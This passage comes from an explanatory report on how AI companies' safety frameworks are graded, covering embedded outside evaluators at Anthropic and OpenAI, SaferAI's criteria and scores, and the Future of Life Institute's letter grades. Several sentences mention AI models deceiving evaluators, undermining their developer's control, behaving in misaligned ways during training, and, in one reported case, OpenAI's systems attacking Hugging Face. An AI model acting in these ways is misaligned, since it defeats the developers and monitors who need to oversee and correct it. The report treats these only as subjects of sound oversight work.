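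Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit, and that staff may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But staff may also censor themselves, and an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. Reviewers may also see sensitive technical information, which could leak. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and limiting what each can see.

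### Assessors inside the companies

By late 2026, some outside evaluators had more access than a typical reviewer. They mainly assess models, training and monitoring, and were not applying the GovAI rubric, but their work could supply evidence that graders usually lack.

The first argument for such access is that testing a finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's systems to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

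In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this information and share their evidence and conclusions.

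Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must largely trust METR's judgement of it.

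How far they should trust it is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the access began that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which is evidence that it doesn't simply defer to the company. But the objection about authority stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to having resident bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

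OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the others. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

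Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

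Under its terms, Apollo can publish information from interviews with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation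 with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These assessments could give someone grading OpenAI's framework good evidence about its credibility, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect a model working against the company. They are much less likely to show whether safety staff have enough resources and independence, because people tend to discuss such things in conversations and messages with colleagues, which the assessors have the most trouble accessing.

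## Reception and later scorecards

Researchers have cited and criticized the GovAI rubric, but apparently none has published a full set of grades for a real framework. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, though they would have missed one that appeared only on an organization's website or that a government kept internal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the rubric but does not apply it. The most substantial response came from SaferAI, the research group that had compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies before the rubric appeared.

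### SaferAI's criticism of the rubric

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, build on GovAI's case for grading and add that comparing companies' frameworks shows what is feasible. Once one company has promised annual outside audits, for example, its competitors would struggle to argue that the idea is premature. Stelling and colleagues expect the results to help investors, as well as businesses that build products on AI models and could inherit the risks.

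The rubric and the Federation of American Scientists essay have both been described as proposals that nobody had applied. This is a little unfair to Titus, who had assessed two policies without scoring them.

Their main criticism is that criteria like "robustness" are important properties, but the rubric doesn't specify which practices would satisfy them. Alaga and colleagues had largely conceded this but defended some of the vagueness because good practice may be hard to specify in advance.

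SaferAI and GovAI look for much the same things. To assess robustness, SaferAI checks for safety buffers, quantitative thresholds, several ways of identifying risks and defined stress tests, and three of those four resemble the rubric's indicators. But SaferAI decides beforehand what earns points. Anthropic got 100% for the frequency of its evaluations because it tied them both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Someone using the GovAI rubric would have to judge whether three months is often enough, and might judge differently a year later if models were improving faster.

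GovAI's defense is most convincing where the science is undeveloped. SaferAI grades companies on whether they express the risk they will tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity, and all twelve companies got zero on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for this analysis may not exist yet. If so, a company that invented a figure could outscore one that explained why it had none.

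### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and decides how much risk to accept, how it reduces them, and how it governs the process. For each company and criterion, the researchers give a score from 0% to 100%, quotations from the framework, their reasons and suggestions for improvement. According to the first version of the study, from December 2025, one researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, and two colleagues then reviewed the scores.

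In the revised version, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The abstract gives 51% instead, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis, the highest score of any single company, rather than the 39% that would come from combining the best practices of all twelve.

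Companies would gain the most from adopting their peers' practices in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company combining the best existing practices would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks and nuclear operators but mostly haven't. Nine of the twelve companies made no commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and only Anthropic clearly has an executive responsible for risk.

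On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capabilities. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, though companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to write because they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI assesses whether a framework contains a commitment, but not whether the commitment is good enough or whether the company keeps it. For example, xAI got one of the top scores, 75%, for committing to publish information about risks. Yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. This would count against xAI under the GovAI rubric's compliance criterion.

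SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with its framework. G42 came second on governance with 38%, and got 90% for promising annual external audits. Good advice could explain these scores, but a company advised by its grader also learns what the grader wants to read. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so readers can at least check the scores against the framework's text.

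### The Future of Life Institute's index

The best-known letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader scorecard published in July. Frameworks are one of its six areas, which also include current harms, information sharing and existential safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise, gave each company one letter per area, and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

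This resembles the survey GovAI proposed, but panels and letter grades are common enough that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, and its discussion of related work doesn't mention the GovAI rubric. Robert Trager, who joined the panel in 2026, also holds a post at GovAI, but that doesn't show he graded with the rubric. The panel is much smaller than GovAI advised, and the institute doesn't report how much the experts disagreed.

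The table gives the 2026 grades for frameworks beside those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

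Four of these companies (Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) have no published framework, so a grader could not have applied the GovAI rubric to them. The experts raised the grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

Scores from different scorecards are hard to compare. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which would have been an F in the Leverhulme review of 2023, where everything below 50% failed. The institute's experts gave the company a B-, but they also had a newer policy to assess. SaferAI graded the one that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, while the institute collected evidence until June 3. Neither assessment covered version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8.

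Two other scorecards have different aims. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked on the Leverhulme review, evaluates companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks in general. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' technical safety research for its grades on existential safety. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker is closer to a compliance review, since it tracks whether companies have kept the promises they made at the Seoul summit.

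### How much of the rubric the scorecards cover

Neither SaferAI nor the institute organized its scorecard around GovAI's seven criteria, so the match is approximate:

| Criterion | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute (framework grades only) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Partly: do companies justify their thresholds and safeguards? | Partly: experts can judge whether the plan is adequate |
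| Robustness | Partly: safety buffers, monitoring, search for unknown risks | Partly: monitoring, varied ways of identifying risks |
| Feasibility | No | No |
| Compliance | Partly: risk owners, audits, ways to report breaches | Partly: risk owners, oversight |
| Empowerment | Partly: can risk staff challenge management? | Partly: can leaders overrule safety staff? |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes |
| External scrutiny | Yes | Yes |

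Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score high on their 65 criteria to also do well on the GovAI rubric. They don't test this, and it is more plausible for some criteria than for others. A framework that describes its procedures in detail and promises outside audits should do well on transparency and external scrutiny under either system.

For feasibility, the relationship may even be negative, because SaferAI gives more points for strict and specific commitments, which are usually harder to keep, and doesn't consider whether a company has the money or skills to keep them. The relationship is also doubtful for empowerment. OpenAI got 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, although its leaders can make decisions without the group. SaferAI accounted for that under a separate criterion, on which OpenAI got 50%, the joint highest score. A grader assessing the group's autonomy with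 the GovAI rubric might well be harsher.

The word "highly" is also a problem, because the best framework scored only 34%. Even if both systems ranked the companies in the same order, GovAI's graders might still give the top company mostly Ds.

### Why the scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI places Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while the institute's experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Meta leads mainly because it scored higher on risk analysis (27% to 21%). For each area of risk, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. This earned it 75% on the criterion for describing in words how much risk is tolerable. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Under SaferAI's weights, the difference on that criterion gives Meta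 an advantage of about 1.5 points in the overall score, which is more than its whole lead. Google DeepMind scored higher on safeguards (27% to 20%).

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute had also recognized Meta as the only company with outcome-based thresholds, but considered the trigger for safeguards too high. In the version that SaferAI graded, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might never cross it if a competitor's model could do the same. In 2026, the experts praised Meta's threat modeling but criticized its coverage of chemical and biological risks and the board's lack of power over releases. SaferAI rewarded Meta for stating clearly what it wants to prevent, but the experts were free to mark the company down because that statement commits it to so little.

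### Has grading led to a race to the top?

GovAI hoped that public grades would make companies compete to have the best framework. Stelling and colleagues believe that companies often respond to public evaluation, but the research they cite isn't about AI companies. Three of the four works deal with corporate responsibility or the public shaming of corporate offenders. The fourth is about contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents and is presumably a mistake in the references.

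Some companies have weakened their frameworks even though outsiders were already publishing grades. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, no longer names the councils that oversee the framework. It also no longer includes a doubling of the rate of progress as a benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research. The company may now justify a release partly by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. SaferAI lowered several scores for both companies and found no clear justification for the changes to their frameworks.

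In 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Some of their frameworks now make strict safeguards depend on what competitors do, so when one company lowers its standard, the others can lower theirs. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- despite the loss of its pause pledge. The experts still considered the framework the most detailed, and credited it for outside reviews and for naming an officer responsible for the policy. A single grade combines these strengths with the loss of the pledge, so readers see only a slight improvement. Separate grades for credibility and transparency would probably have moved in opposite directions.

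The experts may not have thought much better of Anthropic's framework than the 2025 panel did. Two of that panel's eight members had left, and Trager was new. The institute also seems to round down, since it gave Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 a C+, and a B- starts at 2.7. If it grades frameworks the same way, Anthropic's framework score could have risen by anything from 0.01 to almost 0.7. OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. The results table shows a drop from C+ to C, although the text beside it still gives a C+.

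There is also evidence of improvement. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. Meta described its risk identification and threat modeling in more detail. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to complete its survey of companies, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic told the institute that it would soon publish its whistleblower policy, and had done so by mid-2026.

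The grades did not necessarily cause the changes that followed. Meta's survey response is the clearest case of a company doing what a grader asked, though filling in a survey takes little effort and doesn't make any model safer. Legal duties are a strong alternative explanation for the better frameworks, because companies published fuller versions as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

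Companies also imitate one another, whether or not they are graded. Williams and Freund note that many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They hope that other companies will adopt Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap, but worry that some will use its new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

SaferAI's suggestions, which cover all 780 combinations of company and criterion, would allow a better test of whether grading works. Researchers could check which suggestions the companies adopt in later versions of their frameworks. If a company adopted a specific suggestion that was not already in the law or a competitor's framework, grading would be a much more likely cause of the change.
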